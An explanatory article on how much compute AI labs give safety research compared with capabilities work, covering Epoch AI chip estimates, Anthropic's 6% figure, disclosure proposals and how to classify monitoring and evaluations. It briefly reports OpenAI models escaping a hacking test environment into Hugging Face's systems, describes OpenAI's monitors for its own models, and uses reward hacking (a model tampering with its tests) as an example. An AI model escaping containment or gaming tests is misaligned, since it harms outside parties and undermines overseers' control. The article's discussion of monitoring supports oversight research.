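# Does AI safety research get enough compute compared with capabilities research?

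## What compute is and what "enough" could mean

Compute is the processing power of AI chips over time. AI labs, the companies or company divisions that develop AI models, use it to train their models, run them for customers and study them. That study includes safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, and capabilities research, which aims to make them more capable. Both use the same chips, so until a lab can get more, giving more compute to one leaves less for the other. Whether safety research gets enough depends partly on how much it gets, which labs publish little about, and partly on what "enough" means.

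Safety research includes several fields. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it will help someone break into a computer network. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to reliably do what their developers and users intend. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is often both safer and more useful.

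### Chips, GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

An AI model is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs improve, and running the model combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and AI chips do many of these operations at once. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy.

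Much of the industry rents its chips, and the natural unit for a renter is the GPU-hour, or one AI chip running for one hour. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed a cloud price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H100. At that price, running 100 H100s for a week, or 16,800 GPU-hours, would have cost about $25,000 to $50,000. GPU-hour prices have since risen, by about 30% in the early months of 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

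Old chips do less arithmetic per hour than new ones, so comparisons between labs need a common unit. The H100-equivalent expresses a chip's capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it as the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) that a chip can theoretically perform per second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about two and a half.

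H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, which can differ greatly from how much useful work they do. The unit treats the H800, a variant of the H100, as equal to the H100 because their peak speeds match, even though the H800 has worse memory and slower connections to other chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents may therefore overstate the compute available to a safety team working on older chips, depending on the job.

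### Where a lab's compute goes

Compute is mainly divided into inference, which means running finished models, and research compute, which a lab uses to develop and study them. The terms overlap a little because researchers also run models to test them or generate training data, but company accounts generally use "inference" for the cost of serving customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024 it had spent about $5 billion on research and about $2 billion on inference. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Companies with few customers spend a larger share on research. The Chinese developer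 Z.ai, for example, spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025.

Of the work that uses research compute, outsiders hear most about the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, companies spend research compute on smaller experiments, trial runs to check that a design will work, synthetic data (training material generated by models) and whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share by comparing each company's research compute spending over a period with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later. The estimated share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively.

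The OpenAI figure rests on several guesses. Its largest component is GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated by multiplying a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by the hourly price, which gives a wide range. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research amount was spread over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. Without the doubling, final runs would make up about 12% of the total instead of 9.6%, which is a small change.

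A more serious caveat is that these are shares of money. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers debug them, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on final training. Even if it bought only half as much, final runs would account for about 18% of the arithmetic at OpenAI and 37% at MiniMax, still a minority. Final training is also becoming harder to separate from other work. Epoch AI has pointed out that developers now rely on synthetic data and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which can use a great deal of compute and make models more capable without appearing in the usual counts of training compute. Three companies are a small sample, and the largest labs may have changed since 2024, but nothing here suggests that final runs use most of the chips.

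If OpenAI had spent a tenth as much on safety research as on its final training runs in 2024, safety would have received about $50 million, or 1% of research compute, though a tenth might sound fairly generous. Because final training runs use a small share of research compute, safety projects compete mainly with other experiments, which a lab can usually shrink or postpone one at a time.

### How much the largest labs have

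Epoch AI's latest estimates for five leading labs cover everything they use, for research and customers together, at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
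| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure has a firm starting point because the company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that capacity, using the power draw of each Nvidia model and the mix that Nvidia was selling, then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gave 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, but two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic would alone supply 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Google and Meta also use their chips to rank adverts, and Google rents some to cloud customers, so outsiders can only guess how the chips are divided.

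If half of OpenAI's total compute went to research, 1% of its research compute was roughly 8,700 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $150 million a year at $2 an hour each. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, so a shortage of chips for safety work inside a lab results mainly from how that lab divides the chips it has.

Compute figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute is the company's largest operating expense, according to its share prospectus. A safety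 allotment that looked large in 2024 and had not grown since would now be a very small share of a company's compute.

### Four meanings of "enough"

Safety research can get a tiny share of the chips even when no safety project is waiting for any, so whether it gets enough compute depends on what "enough" means. It could mean a fair share of the total, an absolute amount that lets the necessary projects run, a point beyond which more compute would add little, or a pace that keeps up with capabilities. An invented lab, Larkmoor, can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its figures are in H100-equivalents.

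| Larkmoor | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Research compute | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safety research | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety share of research compute | 4% | 2% |
| Needed for safety projects the lab considers necessary | 7,000 | 24,000 |

**Fair share.** Larkmoor fails this test in both years if safety's fair share is 10% of research compute, but passes in year one if it is 3%. Applying the test requires a count of safety compute, a count of the total and a rule for classifying work that serves both safety and capabilities. The fair percentage can't be measured, so it has to be based on something else, such as a promise the lab made, a comparison with other labs or an argument about how dangerous the models are. It also has to be clear which total the percentage refers to, because Larkmoor's 4% of research compute is only 2% of all the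 compute it uses. Anthropic's own figure, about 6% for one week in July 2026 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), is a share of research compute. A larger share can also be a smaller amount. One per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 would have been $50 million, while 20% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year would have been $28 million.

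"Enough" could mean **an absolute amount** that covers a lab's necessary safety projects. In year one Larkmoor needs 7,000 H100-equivalents for these projects and has 10,000, so it passes, whatever one thinks of the 4%. In year two its models are larger and take more compute to test, so the need rises to 24,000, and even twice the old allotment falls short. Applying this standard requires a list of projects, the GPU-hours each needs, the reason each is necessary, and ideally a record of what teams cut down or dropped for lack of chips. The result depends on what counts as "necessary", since a lab can pass by writing a short list. It also depends on timing, because 2,000 chips for a year and 24,000 chips for a month provide the same GPU-hours, but only the second would let a team retrain a large model just before its release.

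**Little left to gain.** A lab can run everything it considers necessary and still have good uses for more compute. Suppose that in year one another 10,000 H100-equivalents would let Larkmoor's interpretability team study the lab's largest model instead of a small stand-in, and finish in four months instead of nine. The project is then compute-limited, meaning that it would progress noticeably faster if it had more compute and nothing else changed. Now suppose the team has six people, who already take longer to make sense of their results than the chips take to produce them. Extra chips would stand idle, and Larkmoor would pass this test with the same 4%. Telling these cases apart takes evidence such as how a team's output changed when its allotment rose or fell, and how long its jobs wait in the queue. Full use of the chips is weaker evidence of a compute shortage than it seems, because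 researchers with free compute can usually find something to run on it. Of the four tests, this one is probably closest to the decision a lab actually faces about where to put its next thousand chips.

**Pace.** Between the two years, Larkmoor doubled its safety compute, while the rest of its research compute rose about fourfold, from 240,000 to 980,000, so by this count safety fell behind. But compute is only a stand-in for progress. Slower growth may be enough if safety methods come to need less compute, and even equal growth may fall short if each new model takes more compute to study than the last. Judging pace requires several years of figures that the lab has counted the same way each time, because even accurate figures for a single week can't show a trend. It also requires some measure of results, such as whether the lab finished its evaluations before each release and whether those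 evaluations caught the faults that users later found.

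## How to decide what counts as safety compute

Two labs that use their chips in exactly the same way can publish very different shares of compute for safety. The share depends on which total a lab divides by, how it classifies its work, including work that makes models both safer and more capable, and whether it counts routine misuse monitoring and pre-release testing as research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and includes a made-up example of such a disclosure. The figures don't come from any real lab, but they make it easy to see how much each choice about what counts as safety compute matters.

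| Category | What it includes | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Running models for users, where the lab then trains on the results | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | All research outside the next row | 64% |
| Other research | Research that does little to make models more capable | 4% |
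| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new chips not yet in use | 7% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) treat "other research" as safety research in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. This is a simplification, because the category's definition concerns only capabilities, so it could also include research on how to fit a finished model into a customer-service product, for example. The calculations below also treat the whole 4% as safety research.

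### Which total to divide by

In the example, safety research uses 4% of the lab's total compute, or 4.3% if idle chips are excluded. Research of all kinds makes up 68% of the total, so safety's share of research compute is 5.9%. The customer use that feeds training, which is another 2% of the total, could also be counted as research because it helps build the next model. Safety's share would then be 5.7%.

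Research compute is usually the better base for judging a lab's priorities, because it covers the chips that safety and capabilities researchers could both use. But safety's share of research compute can rise without safety researchers getting any more compute. If the example lab moved half of its capabilities compute to serving customers, safety's share of research compute would go from 5.9% to 11.1%, while its share of all compute stayed at 4%. That shift would still matter to someone worried about the pace of AI progress, because capabilities research would have lost half its compute.

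Dean and Larsen invented a second disclosure, for a lab that has deliberately moved compute away from capabilities research. In it, safety research takes 11% of all compute, a little under three times its old share. Its share of research compute rises about sixfold, to 37%, because capabilities research has shrunk to 19% of all compute. If a lab publishes only one of these safety percentages, readers can't calculate the other. They could calculate both if the lab also published the amounts in H100-equivalents.

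### Sorting by team, purpose or effect

The easiest way to count safety compute is to add up what the safety teams use. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job with its owner, the chips it ran on and, for research jobs, the code and data. The owner's name would be enough for a count by team. But safety teams sometimes improve the product, and other teams sometimes run safety experiments. A lab could also double its safety share just by moving a group of engineers to the safety team on its organisation chart.

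Sorting by purpose means classifying each job by why someone ran it. This comes closest to what people usually mean by safety research. But purposes are hard for outsiders to check, and a researcher can have several for the same job. If managers want a higher safety share, researchers will soon learn to report safety as the purpose.

A lab can instead sort compute by how the work affects its models. Dean and Larsen do this, counting compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. A reviewer can at least look for such effects in the code and data, and they suggest using a mixture of AI and human judgement to do so. But effects can take a long time to appear. An interpretability project might lead to an idea for a faster model a year after the lab classified the project as safety work.

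The methods can classify the same job differently. Suppose a safety team trains a coding model to stop tampering with the tests its code is supposed to pass. Such tampering is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The job counts as safety if it is classified by team. Classifying it by purpose depends on whether the team wanted a more honest model or a better programmer, and it may well have wanted both. The job counts as capabilities if it is classified by effect, since a model that no longer cheats probably writes more code that works. Anthropic's figure of about 6% for one week in July 2026 depends on how the company sorted jobs like this one.

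### Where to put mixed-purpose work

Training against reward hacking is mixed-purpose work, which may be common. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities. The group, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal on its blog, expects regulators to struggle to separate the two, partly because companies know much more than regulators about their own research and partly because many cases are ambiguous. The group would prefer to make companies publish whatever they do with compute set aside for safety. Companies would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, because their competitors would get the results too. This rule might work in the future, but it doesn't help anyone count the safety compute labs use now.

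Suppose that a tenth of the capabilities research in the example, or 6.4% of all compute, is mixed-purpose work that the lab could defend as safety. Safety's share of research compute is 5.9% if the lab counts that work as capabilities and about 15% if it counts it as safety. Splitting the work evenly gives 10.6%, but that split is arbitrary because nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a training run's benefit is safety. If most research is mixed-purpose, a tenth is a cautious guess. How a lab classifies this work can therefore change the result more than any choice of total, and a lab that wants readers to trust its figure should give the share both with and without mixed-purpose work counted as safety.

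### The case for counting doubtful work as capabilities

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue for a strict definition of non-capabilities work. They want to slow AI progress through laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities, so they need to define what the limit covers. Under a good definition, in their view, a large cut in the covered compute would slow progress substantially, even if companies renamed or rearranged their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts would also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagreed about how much it helps capabilities.

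A very simple definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because access for outsiders spreads power and information about what models can do. They exclude several kinds of work from the capabilities total, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both of these exemptions and counting that work as capabilities. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, so a reviewer can concentrate on the large jobs.

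Any such definition will misclassify some work, and Westover and Sheffield would much rather label safety work as capabilities than the reverse. This makes sense because they want the definition for a limit on capabilities compute. A company can still run a safety project that is counted as capabilities, although the project has to compete with training runs for limited compute. But if capabilities research is counted as safety, the company can do as much of it as it likes and the limit stops working. The second mistake would also become more common, because a limit gives companies a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research and no reason to do the opposite.

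One objection to their definition is that it undercounts useful safety work. Training a model not to cheat would probably fall outside "narrow" safety, even though it may do more to prevent harm than many projects with no effect on capabilities. Under a limit, companies might even neglect such training for less useful projects that are exempt. Westover and Sheffield answer that they never meant the definition as a perfect test of whether an activity improves capabilities. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for such a test, and they accept that some safety work will be wrongly labelled in exchange for an effective limit.

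Westover and Sheffield's definition is a good one if the aim is to limit capabilities research. It is much less useful for judging whether safety gets enough compute, because they accept mislabeling some of the safety work that needs to be counted. A safety share counted their way is best read as a minimum, and a low share doesn't prove that a lab neglects safety. The figure is still useful, because a lab that chooses its own definition will be tempted to choose a generous one. Dean and Larsen's 4% comes from a similarly strict rule, but the similarity is weak evidence for either proposal because Larsen commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's.

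### Safeguard classifiers

Labs also spend compute on protection that isn't research in the ordinary sense. The safeguard classifiers in the example use 4% of all compute, as much as safety research does. If the lab counts them as safety research, it has to add their 4% to both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 8% out of 72%, or 11%. The classifiers make harm less likely, and running them leaves fewer chips for other things. But the compute they use grows with the number of customers, and researchers learn little about how to make the next model safe from running the same classifier on twice as many conversations.

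Compute is also a poor measure of how much protection a lab provides. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for misuse that uses little compute, which Anthropic runs alongside its other classifiers. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check only requires it to process that instruction and generate a few words. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

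Suppose the example lab found a method that gave the same protection as its classifiers with a quarter of the compute, and used the chips it saved to serve customers. If it counted classifiers as safety research, its safety share would fall from 11% to about 7%. The lab would look better if it kept the wasteful method, which is a good reason to report classifiers separately.

### Monitoring a lab's own models

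Labs increasingly monitor the models they are still developing, and this is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the monitoring system that the company expanded afterwards. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

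OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring of all tool use. The company estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", but says this varies substantially between jobs.

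The 20% is therefore a percentage of the compute that runs the monitored models. It is not a share of OpenAI's total compute or research compute, and it is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023. For every 100 GPU-hours the monitored models use, the monitors use about 20 more, or about a sixth of the combined total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, also read the figure as an addition to the compute used for the work that the system covers. In reinforcement learning, the 20% presumably applies only to the inference a model runs when it attempts tasks, and not to the compute the lab then uses to adjust the model according to the results.

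To turn this into a safety share, an outsider would need to know how much inference OpenAI monitors, which the company's statement doesn't include. Suppose the lab in the invented disclosure monitors inference that takes up 30% of its compute, all of it for capabilities research. At OpenAI's rate, the monitors would use another 6% of the lab's compute, 1.5 times as much as all of its safety research. If the lab had counted the monitors as capabilities and now counted them as safety, its safety share would rise from 5.9% to 14.7%. If the monitored inference took up only 5% of its compute, the share would rise to 7.4%.

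This monitoring is clearly for safety, and AI Futures Project lists better monitoring of running models as one use for safety compute. But OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring, so monitoring is also part of what it now takes to train a stronger model. If a lab doubled its monitored training, its monitoring would roughly double too. If that monitoring counted as safety compute, safety's share could hold steady through a large expansion of capabilities research, even if safety researchers got no more chips.

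Monitoring should therefore be a separate category. Dean and Larsen's log would make this easy, because it records monitoring as a separate type of work and links each monitor to the job it watches. A lab could then report how much of its monitoring covers research and how much covers customers. Their public categories are less helpful, because they define safeguard classifiers as monitors for misuse and don't make clear where monitors of a lab's own training belong.

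### Tests before release

A lab tests a model before release to decide whether to release it, which seems closer to quality control than research. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results also help the company choose which safeguards to release with a model and what its next round of safety training and research should focus on. Dean and Larsen count evaluations as internal inference, along with the coding agents that a lab's own staff use, and divide that category by whether the work significantly affects capabilities.

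Tests of dangerous abilities are hard to classify under this division. A test of how well a model can hack also shows its developers how well it programs, which is useful to a team trying to improve it. Anthropic uses "safety eval" for tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from tests of specific capabilities, so a test of hacking skill would not count. But OpenAI extended its monitoring in August 2026 because of evidence about Astra's hacking skill.

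It seems reasonable to count designing new safety tests as research, along with experiments to find out why a model failed one. Running a fixed set of tests before every release is more like a routine part of releasing models, and a lab can report the compute for it alongside the compute for its classifiers and monitors.

### How far the choices can move the figure

The effects of these choices also add up. If the example lab relabels a tenth of its capabilities research as safety and counts its classifiers as well, safety research comes to 14.4% of all compute. Research compute, now including the classifiers, is 72% of the total, so safety's share of that is 20%. The strictest count, which uses all compute as the base, gives the same lab a safety share of 4%. The lab could truthfully publish either figure, or almost anything in between, without changing how it uses its compute.

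## How to read what AI labs disclose about their safety compute

Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. This is probably the best public figure for how a leading lab divides its research compute. A broader definition of safety would give a higher number, though, and one week can't show whether the share is rising or falling. OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar figure. People sometimes compare labs by counting safety publications or staff instead, but neither is a good guide to compute.

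### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic proposed three measurements that would let the public follow AI development: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how a lab divides its compute. It included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic made the estimate to help measure the pace of AI progress, and finding out whether its safety teams have enough chips would take a different kind of study.

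The count covers July 13 to July 20. Anthropic left two kinds of compute out of the safety total, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The first was compute for mixed-purpose work, so training a coding model not to cheat on its tests would usually count toward the other 94%. The second was the compute that runs safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic treats as a separate pool.

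Anthropic rightly calls the 6% conservative for these reasons. How conservative it is depends mainly on how much mixed-purpose work the company does. A broad count would give 11% if such work took another 5% of research compute, and 26% if it took another 20%. For a reader who wants to know how much Anthropic does to make its models safe, 6% is best treated as a minimum.

The company also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute doesn't directly measure a lab's total effort on safety. This is plausible, because a researcher can study how a finished model behaves without training it again, though testing a new training method may require training several models. A small safety share could therefore be reasonable, but the share alone doesn't show whether safety teams have enough compute. A lab could report 6% whether its safety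 teams had all the chips they could use or spent half their time waiting for them.

A week is also a short time in a lab's schedule. If a training run that was using 20% of Anthropic's research compute had ended and its chips had gone to serving customers, safety's share would have risen from 6% to 7.5%. Running several pre-release evaluations in the same week could also change the share. Anthropic expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down, and describes the measurements as prototypes. It also says comparisons between labs would need a common method and independent checks.

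### The disputed 12%

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure from the same week, about 12%, measures. IT之家 reported that safety research took about 12% of the compute used for AI research that AI carries out. EconoTimes reported that this AI-driven research took about 12% of all Anthropic's research compute. IT之家's version would mean that safety gets twice as large a share of the compute for AI-driven research as it does of research compute overall, while EconoTimes's version doesn't measure safety's share.

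Either account could be true. Safety researchers may rely more on AI agents than colleagues whose compute goes mostly to training runs, which would fit the first account. Anthropic's separate measure of how much research AI does is relevant to the second. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and documents for July and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and another Claude model graded how automated they were. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work. Those tasks could easily use only 12% of research compute if they tended to be small.

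Both accounts put safety's share of all research compute at 6%, so whichever account is correct, it is wrong to quote 12% as Anthropic's safety share or to add the two figures to get 18%. Anyone who wants to use the 12% for something else would first need to check which quantity Anthropic used it to describe.

### What 6% amounts to

A small share of a very large lab's compute can still be a lot of chips. Converting the 6% into an amount of compute requires knowing Anthropic's total compute in July 2026 and the share used for research. Epoch AI has estimated both, but for 2025. The calculation below starts from Epoch's estimate of total compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, and makes rough assumptions about growth since then and research's share.

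| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute, December 2025 | 842,000 | 1,190,000 | 1,717,000 |
| Growth by mid-July 2026 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| Research's share of the total | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Research compute | 505,000 | 1,190,000 | 2,576,000 |
| Safety research at 6% | 30,000 | 71,000 | 155,000 |

The middle column is based on Anthropic's compute doubling in six months, because its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. The number of chips may have grown more slowly, since rental prices rose. Research took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025, but serving customers probably took a larger share by the following summer, so the middle column uses 50% for research. The low and high columns show the results if every guess is wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well within that range.

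Anthropic's spending offers a partial check. The company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in question, or about $770 million a week. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research spending went to safety, safety research cost about $23 million that week. Renting 71,000 H100-equivalents for a week at $2 an hour each would cost about $24 million. The match supports the estimate of total compute, but it doesn't test the guess that 50% went to research, because both calculations assume it.

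The starting figure for 2025 is also uncertain. It relies mainly on OpenAI's memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. If its compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year and that Amazon's and Google's chips may cost it less than Nvidia's. These are reasonable, and the two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic make a total as low as 730,000 seem unlikely. Still, the discrepancy is another reason to treat the amount as tens of thousands of chips, possibly somewhat over a hundred thousand, rather than rely on the figure of 71,000.

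Even the low estimate, 30,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $530 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. That could be plenty, depending on what the necessary projects cost, even if 6% looks like a poor share.

### What the other labs have published

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, but it does not seem to have published how it divides research compute between safety and other work. Neither the 20% monitoring overhead Constantin reported nor the 20% the company promised in 2023 shows that division.

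Outsiders have trouble estimating even Google DeepMind's total compute. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half DeepMind used, and concluded that the lab probably had between one third and two thirds of Google's AI compute. Alphabet's accounts also list $16.76 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Most of that seems to be shared AI research, but it also includes some philanthropy and legal costs, and part of the research spending goes to staff and data rather than compute. Estimating DeepMind's safety compute from these figures would take several more guesses, each with little evidence to support it.

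Meta has said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business, which includes the AI systems that choose posts and adverts for users. Epoch AI notes that Meta doesn't disclose hard numbers on how it allocates compute. Epoch AI assumed, in what it calls a "vibe-sy" estimate, that Meta's frontier AI lab used between 33% and 80% of the company's compute.

The spending figures available for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are more useful in one respect, because they separate research compute from the cost of serving customers, but they don't list safety separately. No figure for safety's share of compute is widely known for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI) or any leading Chinese lab, though one could have gone unnoticed in a filing or technical report.

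If a lab doesn't publish its safety share, that is weak evidence that the share is low. A lab with a high share has a reason to publish it, but labs also have commercial reasons to keep their use of compute secret. For instance, a rival could learn how much a lab is betting on larger models. And since Anthropic published its figure as part of a campaign for slower AI development, labs that don't support the campaign may have stayed quiet for that reason.

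### Outside checks and scorecards

Anthropic chose the rules for its 6% figure, classified the work and calculated the figure itself. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like this one, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Lifland (2026) goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposing that every frontier company regularly report its compute use to outside auditors.

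A recent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much the public might learn from such checks. METR spent time inside Anthropic to judge how far AI is speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

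An audit of safety compute could well end up the same way. The auditors might confirm that 6% is correct under Anthropic's rules but keep confidential the list of projects that a sceptic would need to judge those rules. The audit would still be useful, because it could catch a lab that counted a training run for a new product as safety research, and readers would no longer have to trust the company's arithmetic. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access alone doesn't always settle a question. A compute share should be easier to verify than the effect of AI on research speed, because logs record which jobs ran on which chips.

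In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Outsiders with this access could probably also check how OpenAI divides compute between safety and capabilities research, if OpenAI asked them to and gave them the logs.

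Safety scorecards depend much more on what companies choose to report. The best known is the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of independent experts grade the companies. Part of the panel's evidence comes from the institute's 34-question *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing and six concern outside testing before a model's release, so at most 12 could concern how a company divides its compute.

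Even a direct question might not produce a usable number, since most of the questions are multiple choice and companies can skip any of them. It would help that the institute keeps the same questions between editions, so readers can compare answers over time, and plans to publish all responses in full after grading.

### Counting safety publications

One substitute for missing compute figures is the share of a lab's published research that concerns safety. Lennart Finke estimated this share for three labs in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026). Finke used a program to collect the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A Google model, Gemini Flash 3, then estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or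 no and fitted a curve for each lab to show how its safety share changed over time.

The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who had expected the data to match Anthropic's reputation for safety. Finke wrote that someone judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the labs' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and Finke called the count accurate but doubted its connection to what people want to know.

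The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so moving one post from "other" to "safety" changes that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic has about 17 posts a year, so one post changes its share by about 6 points. Google DeepMind has far more papers, but an index of papers isn't comparable to a company blog, where a post may announce a major product. Titles also often don't show whether work that makes a model more reliable was meant for safety, sales or both.

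Readers of Finke's post on an online forum found larger problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the program had missed, so its measured safety share is too low. If more of its safety work moved to that site over the years, the move could also explain some of the decline. Finke agreed to add the site in a later version. Another reader pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. The comparison would be fairer if it covered only research on frontier language models.

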